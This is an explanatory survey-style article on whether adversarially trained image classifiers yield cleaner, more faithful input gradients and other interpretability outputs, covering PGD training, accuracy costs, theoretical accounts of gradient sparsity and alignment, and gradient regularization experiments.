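# How well interpretability tools work on adversarially trained networks

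## Adversarial training and the tools for looking inside a network

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep its answer the same when an input is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. Researchers developed it as a defence against attacks, mostly for image classifiers, which take in a picture and score each label on a fixed list. From 2017 on, several groups reported that networks trained this way also seemed easier to inspect. Tools that often produce images like television static on an ordinary classifier produced pictures in which people could recognize objects. It is less clear that the tools also described the network better. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), still treated the idea that robust networks are easier to understand as a hypothesis that needed confirmation, though much research already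 relied on it.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

A classifier contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses labelled images to adjust the weights and lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Most of the relevant experiments used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write that such a change exists for virtually any image that an ordinary network classifies correctly, and that it can be too small for a person to notice. Random noise has to be very strong before it changes the label. Both facts fit a geometric picture in which an image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the network divides this space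 into regions, one per label. The nearest border is far away in most directions but very close in a few, and an attack is a search for one of those few directions.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

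The two norms allow different attacks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to four of the 255 brightness steps. An L2 budget of 3 lets the attacker change every value by about two steps, or change nine values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

### Training as a min-max problem

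Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small over images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the perturbation and S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. Training performs the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the inner maximum is small for some image, no attack within the budget works on it.

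Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. For each training image, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to every input value. Its sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how fast.
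3. Take a step of fixed size α that increases the loss. Under an L-infinity budget each value moves by α in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under an L2 budget the whole image moves a distance α along the gradient.
4. If the step has left the budget, project back to the nearest allowed point. For L-infinity this means clipping each value to within ε of the original, and for L2 it means shrinking the perturbation until its length is ε.
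5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, then update the weights on the resulting image, with its original label, as if it were an ordinary training example.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one L-infinity step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and stops there.

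The loss surface has many separate peaks and each run of PGD climbs only one, so a few steps might not find anything close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off after a few steps. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the runs ended at different peaks with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Because this evidence is empirical and not a proof, later evaluations use stronger and more varied attacks than the one used in training.

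The simplest inspection tool displays the same input gradient that this loop uses, so adversarial training acts directly on what people later look at.

### What robustness costs

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, trained three convolutional networks with what had become the usual ImageNet recipe in interpretability research: an L2 budget of 3, a step size of 0.5 and 7 PGD steps, over 90 passes through the data. (Seven steps of 0.5 add up to 3.5, just enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget.) They compared each network with a standard model of the same architecture. They used the same attack settings for testing as for training.

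| Network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Under attack, standard | Under attack, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52% | 39.83% | 0.18% | 22.27% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78% | 43.57% | 0.08% | 31.23% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 57.90% | 0.35% | 36.11% |

Adversarial training lowers the accuracy of ResNet-50, the main network studied in this literature, by 18 percentage points on unmodified photographs. It raises the network's accuracy under attack from almost zero to a little over a third.

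Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step needs a full round of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, so *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) estimates the training time as the ordinary time multiplied by the number of attack steps.

The accuracy figures are now too old to show how much accuracy networks lose today when they are made robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with standard models. RobustBench scores its models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The most robust of its 30 ImageNet models, a version of the large transformer Swin-L, has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. On average, the 30 models' clean accuracy is 8.52 points below that of a standard model with the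 same architecture, ranging from 20.51 points below to 0.39 above. This average may slightly understate the gap, since for several architectures Bunzel took the standard accuracy from the original training recipe and left out later, better ones. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so even this comparison doesn't cover the latest networks.

Scale seems to shrink the loss of clean accuracy further. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a one-billion-parameter network on more than a billion web images and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, according to the notes to the released model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a robust version of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on their labels.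 The robust version scored 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack, while OpenAI's standard CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. The clean scores differ by less than two points, but the robust model was larger and learned from a different and bigger dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Standard models are still not robust to adversarial attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that nearly all of them fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

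These newer numbers can't be compared directly with the 57.90%, because the budget, the norm and the attack all differ, but the overall direction is clear enough. Most of the evidence on interpretability comes from the older kind of robust network, which is a markedly worse classifier than the standard network it is compared with. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by running many of their comparisons only on images that both networks classify correctly. For ResNet-50, that left 27,343 of the 50,000 validation images.

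### The tools

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an image that estimates how much each input pixel matters for a prediction. The simplest kind plots the size of the input gradient at every pixel. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) caution that gradient-based explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which may differ from the effect of removing the pixel.

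Feature visualization starts from noise and adjusts the pixels, again by following gradients, until the image strongly activates one chosen unit (a single neuron or channel in a hidden layer). The resulting image is supposed to show what the unit responds to. Representation inversion uses the same method to adjust an image until a layer responds to it the same way it responds to a real photograph. If the adjusted image resembles the photograph, the layer has preserved the information a person would need to recognize the photograph.

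Network dissection runs a large set of existing images through the network rather than synthesizing new ones. People have marked the regions of these images that show concepts such as "dog", "striped" or "sky", and the method labels each unit with the concept whose regions best overlap the places where the unit is active. It can only find concepts that people have annotated.

Some units respond to several unrelated things, so any single label for them is misleading. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network trained to separate them by rewriting the layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each feature on the list stands for one thing.

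A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces one of the network's behaviours. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### Legible, faithful, useful

Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process that characterizes a system's computations in terms people can understand. A tool's description must therefore be both accurate and understandable, and it can be one without the other.

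Legibility is how easily a person recognizes something in the output. Faithfulness is how accurately the output reflects what the network computes. A program that drew a neat outline around the main object in any photograph, whatever network it was supposed to explain, would produce legible pictures that contained no information about the network. A printout of all the weights would be faithful but not legible. Researchers can measure legibility by showing people pictures and asking what they see. To measure faithfulness, they must either intervene on the network or its input, for instance by deleting the pixels that a map marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes, or use a network built so that the right answer is known beforehand.

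A tool is useful if people do a task better with it than without it. The task that Räuker and colleagues care about most is finding flaws, such as a classifier that relies on the background of a photograph and ignores the animal in it. A tool's usefulness can also differ from how well it meets the other criteria. Their survey cites an experiment in which real photographs that strongly activate a unit helped people predict its behaviour more than synthesized images did, even though the synthesized images were optimized for that unit.

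A robust network may not see as people do, even when its pictures look right to them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading robust ImageNet models on 1,008 images, each generated so that two of the models confidently disagreed about which of two objects it showed. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each model matched individual people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

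The first of those figures is weaker evidence of a mismatch with people than it seems. On every image, exactly one of the two models agrees with any given participant, so the average over the four models has to be near 50%. The experiment does show that none of the four consistently agrees with people. The fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust models therefore share a good part of human categorization, but a clear gap remains. A recognizable picture from inside such a model is weak evidence about how the model sorts images.

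Adversarial training changes the network rather than the tool, which complicates the results for every tool above. When a saliency map gets cleaner, the map may have become more accurate, or the network may have come to compute something simpler to draw. A simpler computation would still be useful to anyone prepared to use the robust network. It would be little help in explaining the standard one, because a clear map of the robust ResNet-50, with 57.90% accuracy, does not explain the separate standard network, with 76.13%.

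## Why robust models have cleaner input gradients

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted the input gradient of the loss for standard and robust networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad animal classes. The plots looked like noise for standard networks, but for robust networks the large values followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Tsipras and colleagues only scaled the gradients and clipped extreme values, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate processing to get anything recognizable from a standard network. They presented only pictures, without measuring how legible the gradients were, and called the experiments exploratory.

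Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned, but they use the term in two senses. In the first, a single input gradient looks to people like the object or its outline. In the second, used in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness*, changing an image to raise the probability of a class produces features that people associate with that class. Tsipras and colleagues also saw this second effect when they ran PGD on test images with budgets far above those used in training (an L2 length of 40 instead of 1 on the reduced ImageNet). The robust networks yielded images that often passed for members of another class, while the standard networks yielded noisy copies of the original. A long run of PGD adds up gradients taken at many different images, so a recognizable result doesn't guarantee a recognizable gradient at the original image.

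Tsipras and colleagues suggested that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them should end up closer to human vision. This would explain why some inhuman sensitivities disappear, but not why the remaining ones follow edges.

### The attack as a penalty on weights

The effect is easiest to derive for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results and a constant $b$ to get a score, $w\cdot x+b$. It outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score. If the correct label is $y$, the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the output is correct. The input gradient of the score is $w$ for every image, so the gradient is clean exactly when the weights are.

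An L-infinity attacker may move every pixel by up to ε. The most harmful choice is to move each pixel against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ per pixel. Over all pixels this gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\|w\|_1 ,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. The formula is exact. Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training in which every example starts with its margin reduced by ε times the L1 norm.

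If the pixels vary independently once the label is fixed, then under this rule, putting weight on a pixel whose average agreement with the label is smaller than ε reduces the margin more than it increases it. The best weight for that pixel is therefore exactly zero.

An L2 attacker instead lowers the margin by ε times the L2 norm of the weights, $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. A weight much smaller than the others adds almost nothing to this norm, so the penalty shrinks weights but does not particularly push them to zero. The difference matters because adversarial training on ImageNet usually uses an L2 budget.

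### One strong feature against 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a small classification problem in which robust and standard classifiers must rely on different features. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and equals the label 95% of the time. The many weak features are almost pure noise, each following a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η when the label is +1 and −η when it is −1.

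When η = 0.02, a single weak feature has the right sign only 50.8% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the right sign 97.7% of the time.

An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.04 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, which lowers the accuracy of the average to 2.3%. The same attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.96, so it keeps its sign. The example's formulas give the following accuracies, including those of the classifier that best combines all the features for unmodified data.

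| Classifier | Non-zero gradient entries | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 10,000 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination of all features | 10,001 | 99.2% | 9.3% |
| Strong feature alone | 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The penalty rule selects the last row. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.02 to the average margin, but the penalty subtracts 0.04. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.90, and the penalty subtracts the same 0.04. Adversarial training therefore sets all 10,000 weak weights to zero. If each feature were a pixel, the saliency map would change from 10,000 faint dots to one bright dot.

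Both maps are exact, since the gradient of a linear classifier is its weights. The robust map is easier to read only because the robust classifier uses fewer input features.

In this problem, no training method can avoid the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under such an attack, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate when attacked.

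They also looked for the same pattern in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlated only weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

The example depends on the attacker's norm. An L2 attacker must move the weak features by a total length of 2 to bring their average from 0.02 to zero, but only 1 to erase the strong feature. With an L2 budget of 1, the strong feature is useless and the average of the weak ones still gives the right label 84% of the time, so training against that attacker would keep the dense gradient.

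### From linear classifiers to small networks

The derivation above doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because their gradients change from image to image. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They credit Chalasani and colleagues (2020) with an earlier theoretical account for linear classifiers.

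Lunk and colleagues analysed a training objective with three parts. One is the ordinary average loss. Another measures how far an attacker can push the network's score in the wrong direction within the budget. The last is weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights. They let the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow without limit while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero at matched rates. Under these conditions, and some assumptions about the data, they proved that a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier $f$ with the lowest achievable loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, the limit also minimizes

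$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B} .$$

Here μ is the density of the data, α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the network's weights must be to represent $f$. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$, which includes the L1 penalty from the simple derivation.

The theorem covers two labels and one hidden layer. Its vanishing budget is probably a bigger limitation, because sparsity then only decides between classifiers with the same loss. In the problem with 10,000 weak features, a single classifier does best on unmodified data, and it uses every feature. The theorem's selection rule would therefore choose it despite its dense gradient. Adversarial training at ordinary budgets trades accuracy for robustness, and this tradeoff makes the gradient sparse in Tsipras's example.

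Lunk and colleagues illustrated the theorem on two-dimensional data that does contain ties. Inside a central square, the two labels were equally likely, so every boundary through the square was equally good. Standard training produced a jagged boundary there. Training against L-infinity attacks produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where only one of the two gradient entries is large. With L2 attacks, the boundary was still simple but ran roughly diagonally.

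A further gap separates their objective from adversarial training as people practise it. The two coincide only for special loss functions, which don't include the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use. Lunk and colleagues therefore compared them by experiment, training networks with one hidden layer to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They measured the Hoyer sparsity of each gradient $g$ with $d$ entries:

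$$H(g)=\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

The sparsity score is 0 when all entries of the gradient have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. Rescaling the whole gradient doesn't change the score, which is useful because adversarial training also makes gradients smaller overall. The score was about 0.12 after standard training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem.

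The two robust methods behave alike here, but the gradients are far from sparse in the everyday sense. Independent Gaussian noise with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image also has a Hoyer score of about 0.2. The score does not depend on where the large values are, although their arrangement is what lets a person see a frog.

The trend also held in deeper networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, larger L-infinity budgets gave gradients with a smaller L1 norm and a higher Hoyer score. Even small budgets that hardly affected clean accuracy had this effect, which fits the tie-breaking account better than it fits Tsipras's example. Most gradient entries were very close to zero, but few were exactly zero.

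Training ResNet-18 against L2 attacks also lowered the L1 norm, but the Hoyer score stayed about the same or fell slightly. This agrees with the theory, but it also means the theory explains little about the L2-trained networks that most interpretability researchers have studied. If those networks produce cleaner maps, sparsity is unlikely to be the reason.

### Alignment between gradient and image

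Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, gave an explanation based on Euclidean distance, so it suits L2 attacks. For a linear classifier without the constant $b$, the distance from an image $x$ to the decision boundary (the border between two labels) is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,w\rangle|}{\|w\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta| ,$$

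where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient, both treated as lists of numbers. For an image of a given length, the only way to be far from the boundary is for that angle to be close to 0 or 180 degrees. The gradient must then resemble the image or its negative. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression the alignment and compute it for neural networks by putting the network's gradient in place of $w$.

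In a ReLU network, alignment and distance can differ. The score for a class splits exactly into two terms,

$$\Psi(x)=\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle+\beta(x) ,$$

where β collects the contributions of the constants in the network's layers. A large β can keep an image far from the boundary even if the gradient looks nothing like it. Etmann and colleagues derived an upper bound on a linear estimate of the distance. The bound is the alignment plus the size of the β term divided by the length of the gradient, with everything computed on the difference between the predicted class's score and its closest rival's. If β stays small, a robust network must have aligned gradients.

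They tested this on networks made robust by penalizing gradients during training instead of training on attacks. On ImageNet, they trained ResNet-50 with seven penalty strengths and computed 1,000 adversarial examples for each. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary, but the two had no visible correlation across individual images. On MNIST, the correlation across individual images was strong, but the median alignment levelled off in the most robust networks.

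Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between ImageNet and MNIST to non-linearity. On ImageNet, the alignment's share of the upper bound rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the networks became more robust. The researchers conjecture that the penalty makes these networks more linear, which strengthens the link between distance and alignment. MNIST is an easy problem, and the networks trained on it were close to linear from the start. Stronger penalties eventually increased the β term for these networks, and the link weakened.

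The lack of correlation on ImageNet seriously limits the use of alignment for explaining a single prediction, because a well-aligned map is no sign that the network classifies that image robustly. The inner product between image and gradient also had a median near zero in the ImageNet networks, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. Alignment takes the absolute value, so it counts both cases equally. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, since changing the colour space or normalization changes the alignment value.

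A less sparse gradient can have higher alignment. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the dense average has a typical alignment of 2, equal to its distance from the boundary, while the single strong feature has an alignment of 1. The dense gradient is therefore better by Etmann's measure. This suggests that the cause of cleaner gradients in robust networks may depend on the norm of the attack.

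### The direction of the nearest boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) proposed in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that a gradient should show the normal of the nearest decision boundary, which is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For a linear classifier, the gradient is this normal, up to scale.

A ReLU network divides the space of images into many small regions and is linear within each one. The gradient at an image describes the linear function in that image's region. The nearest decision boundary often lies in a different region, with a different linear function, so the gradient may be perpendicular to a surface that isn't one of the network's decision boundaries. This also helps explain why PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every step, finds attacks that the fast gradient sign method misses.

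Wang and colleagues showed that the two directions stay close when the gradient changes slowly. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around $x$, and the nearest boundary point $x'$ lies within that neighbourhood, then

$$\|n-\nabla f(x)\|_2\le\lambda\|x-x'\|_2 ,$$

where $n$ is the gradient at $x'$, perpendicular to the boundary. The proof assumes a slowly changing gradient, which is much of what needs explaining. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that robust predictions and stable gradients tend to go together.

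Their measurements support the link more directly. They ran several attacks on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, kept the closest adversarial example for each photograph, and compared the gradient there with the gradient at the original image. The L2 difference between the two gradients was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50, 0.41 for one trained with an L2 budget of 3, and 2.25 and 1.61 for those trained with L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The robust networks' gradients also stay similar over a longer distance, because their decision boundaries are further from the image. Some of the drop may still come from the gradients' size and not their direction, since adversarial training makes gradients smaller, which also shrinks the difference between them.

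Another of their results counts against boundary normals as the whole explanation. If a standard network's saliency maps are noisy because the gradient doesn't match the boundary normal, then a map that uses the gradient at the boundary should look better. Wang and colleagues built such a map, but on the standard ResNet-50 it picked out the labelled object no better than the plain gradient did. Averaging gradients along the path from the boundary point to the image worked better, and they reason that a single piece of boundary captures too little of the decision. The normal of a standard network's nearest boundary may thus describe that boundary accurately and still look like noise. Adversarial training seems to change the boundary's shape as well as how well the gradient matches its normal.

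### Changes that lead away from real photographs

Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Starting from a given photograph, a few directions in that space lead to other plausible photographs, such as one where the animal has a different pose or a longer ear, but most directions just add a little static. Researchers call the set of plausible images a manifold, and a change that leaves it an off-manifold change.

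Standard training provides no examples off the manifold, so it does little to constrain how the network responds there. The gradient can therefore have large components pointing off the manifold, which look like static. Adversarial training penalizes sensitivity in every direction within the budget, but the network still has to respond to changes that distinguish a cat from a dog, so it keeps more of its sensitivity along the manifold. The remaining gradient looks like a change to the content of the photograph.

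This account fits a similarity between robust classifiers and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Diffusion models learn the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more like real data. Unlike those of standard classifiers, the input gradients of robust classifiers look similar to this score. The similarity is only visual, but it suggests that robust classifiers learn something about how photographs vary, beyond what separates the labels.

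If off-manifold robustness makes input gradients cleaner, a very large perturbation budget should eventually do harm, because it also suppresses the changes that distinguish one class from another. The evidence on budgets is thin. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, report that networks trained with larger budgets have more interpretable saliency maps. Training at these budgets failed from random starting weights, so they started from a network already trained at a smaller budget. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 87% for a reference model trained at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 75% after they extended training to 16/255, and 33% at 32/255. The saliency maps of the 32/255 network could therefore be very clear even though it mislabels two thirds of its images.

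### Robust networks that never saw an attack

If robustness itself produces clean gradients, other ways of making a network robust should produce them too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton tested this in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) with randomized smoothing. This method replaces a network $f$ with its average output over many noisy copies of the input,

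$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_{n}\big[f(x+n)\big] ,$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The network trains on noisy images, without an attacker. When Kaur and colleagues changed images step by step to raise the smoothed network's score for a target class, the images came to resemble that class, as they do for adversarially trained networks.

This is alignment in the sense of repeated steps, and the evidence is again visual. But it does rule out the idea that clean gradients come only from training on PGD attacks. The networks of Etmann and colleagues, also trained without attacks, support the same conclusion. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a partial theoretical reason. It derives how the loss changes with the amount of noise and finds in this an objective that favours aligned gradients. The link may also run in the other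 direction, since training networks to have perceptually aligned gradients made them more robust in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness*.

Smoothing makes it hard to say whether the network or the tool has improved. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_{n}\big[\nabla f(x+n)\big]$$

The right-hand side is also SmoothGrad, a well-known saliency method, applied to the original network $f$. The resulting map is the exact gradient of the smoothed network $\hat f_\sigma$, so it describes precisely how that network's score responds to tiny changes in the input. But it omits any sensitivities of $f$ that the averaging cancelled, which may include those an attacker would exploit.

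### Clean gradients that explain nothing

A gradient can be legible without being faithful. Srinivas and Fleuret raise this problem in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), and a line of algebra is enough to see it. A classifier computes a score $z_k(x)$, called a logit, for each class $k$ and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

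$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities, accuracy and robustness stay the same. However, the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla z_k$ to $\nabla z_k+\nabla h$. If $h(x)=c\,\langle x,v\rangle$, where $v$ is a drawing of a bicycle and $c$ is a large number, the saliency map of every logit will show a bicycle for every photograph.

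The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so neither standard nor adversarial training directly controls the part of the gradient that all the logits share. A saliency map computed from a single logit can therefore include structure that has no influence on the classification.

Whether this affects the experiments above depends on what the researchers differentiated. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss, in which the shared part cancels out. Lunk and colleagues plotted gradients of single logits on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues also used scores from before the softmax. Etmann and colleagues began with single scores, then repeated their analysis on the difference between two scores, where the shared part also cancels. They saw the same patterns, so their results don't depend on the shared part.

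A clean gradient map may reveal little about a network's decision. Lunk and colleagues plotted the gradients of the logits for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The maps were noise on the standard network, but on the robust networks they were sparser and more structured, like the map for the correct class. These maps aren't necessarily wrong, since a robust network may well use parts of a bird to rule out a goldfish. But viewers can't take visible structure as a sign that the network has found evidence for the class.

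Using the loss or the probabilities removes the shared part, but a robust network's gradient can still be noisy. Suppose a probability contains a ripple that moves it up and down by 0.001 and repeats every 0.002 units of pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ripple would almost never change a label, but its slope would exceed 3, whereas a probability that rose evenly from 0 to 1 over the entire brightness range would have a slope of only 1. The saliency map would show mostly ripple. The network could still be robust, because an attacker could use the ripple to change the probability by at most 0.002. Robustness therefore does not by itself guarantee a clean gradient in a non-linear network. The large-budget attacks of Tsipras and colleagues suggest that real robust networks are mostly free of such ripples, because PGD reached recognizable animals of other classes, which it would be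 unlikely to do by following ripples.

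## Training on the input gradient directly

Robust networks have small, orderly input gradients, so researchers have tried training the gradient directly, without adversarial attacks. Some penalize the gradient's size, while others train it to resemble a chosen image. Adversarial training changes a network's robustness, the size of its gradients and their appearance together, and these experiments can partly separate the three.

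### Penalizing the size of the gradient

Gradient regularization adds the squared length of the input gradient to the ordinary loss, with a strength λ that the researcher chooses:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

Updating the weights requires the derivative of this sum, and the penalty already contains a derivative, so the computer backpropagates twice. The first pass goes from the loss back to the pixels to get the input gradient. The second goes back through that whole calculation to find how each weight affects the gradient's length. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this procedure, double backpropagation, in 1992 to help networks generalize.

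A first-order expansion shows why the penalty resembles adversarial training. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\langle\delta,\nabla_x L(x)\rangle .$$

As with the linear classifier, but with the gradient in place of the weights, the worst perturbation of size at most ε raises the loss, to first order, by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$ for an L2 attacker and by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ for an L-infinity attacker. To the same approximation, adversarial training minimizes the ordinary loss plus ε times a norm of the gradient. Finlay and Oberman (2019) point out in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* that penalizing the squared norm instead corresponds to an attacker who can choose a perturbation δ of any size and maximizes the increase in loss minus $\|\delta\|^2/2c$. The maximum is $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|^2$.

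The approximation leaves out curvature, whose contribution grows with the square of the budget. Suppose the loss rises by $t+50t^2$ at a distance $t$ along the worst direction. The slope then accounts for 0.01 of a total rise of 0.015 at a distance of 0.01, but only 0.1 of a total rise of 0.6 at a distance of 0.1. The penalty measures only the slope at the training image, so training can lower it and still leave a steep rise a little further away.

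A loss that is flat at the image and steep nearby also makes the network appear robust when it isn't, because an attack that follows gradients gets no useful direction and fails. Finlay and Oberman recall that this problem, called gradient masking, undermined several earlier defences that relied on small gradients.

### The first tests for robustness and legibility

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that one penalty could improve both robustness and interpretability. They objected to saliency methods that smooth a noisy gradient, because smoothing may hide the network's real sensitivity to background pixels. They preferred to train a network whose raw gradient needed no smoothing.

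Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and on letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). The main attacks were the fast gradient sign method and a version of it that aims for a particular wrong label. The regularized networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks well, especially those with large perturbations, but did much worse against examples made for them specifically. Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that penalizing the input gradient gives at least as much robustness as adversarial training.

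By later standards that conclusion is too strong. They measured accuracy only against single-step attacks, and the adversarial training they compared against also used a single-step attack. Such attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a transformer on single-step attacks, and at one point it was 52% accurate against such attacks but only 9.78% accurate against 100 steps of PGD. Finlay and Oberman, reviewing the work up to 2019, judged that gradient regularization had not yet matched multi-step adversarial training.

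Ross and Doshi-Velez tested legibility in a pilot study with 11 people. Participants saw images that an iterative attack had altered until a network gave the attacker's chosen wrong label, and they named the labels they found most plausible. On MNIST, people picked the attacker's label for 16.4% of the images made with a regularized network and 2.0% of those made with a standard one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. People also found the regularized networks' mistakes reasonable more often than the standard networks' mistakes. The figures were 41.8% against 26.0% on MNIST and 81.5% against 63.3% on SVHN, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08 respectively.

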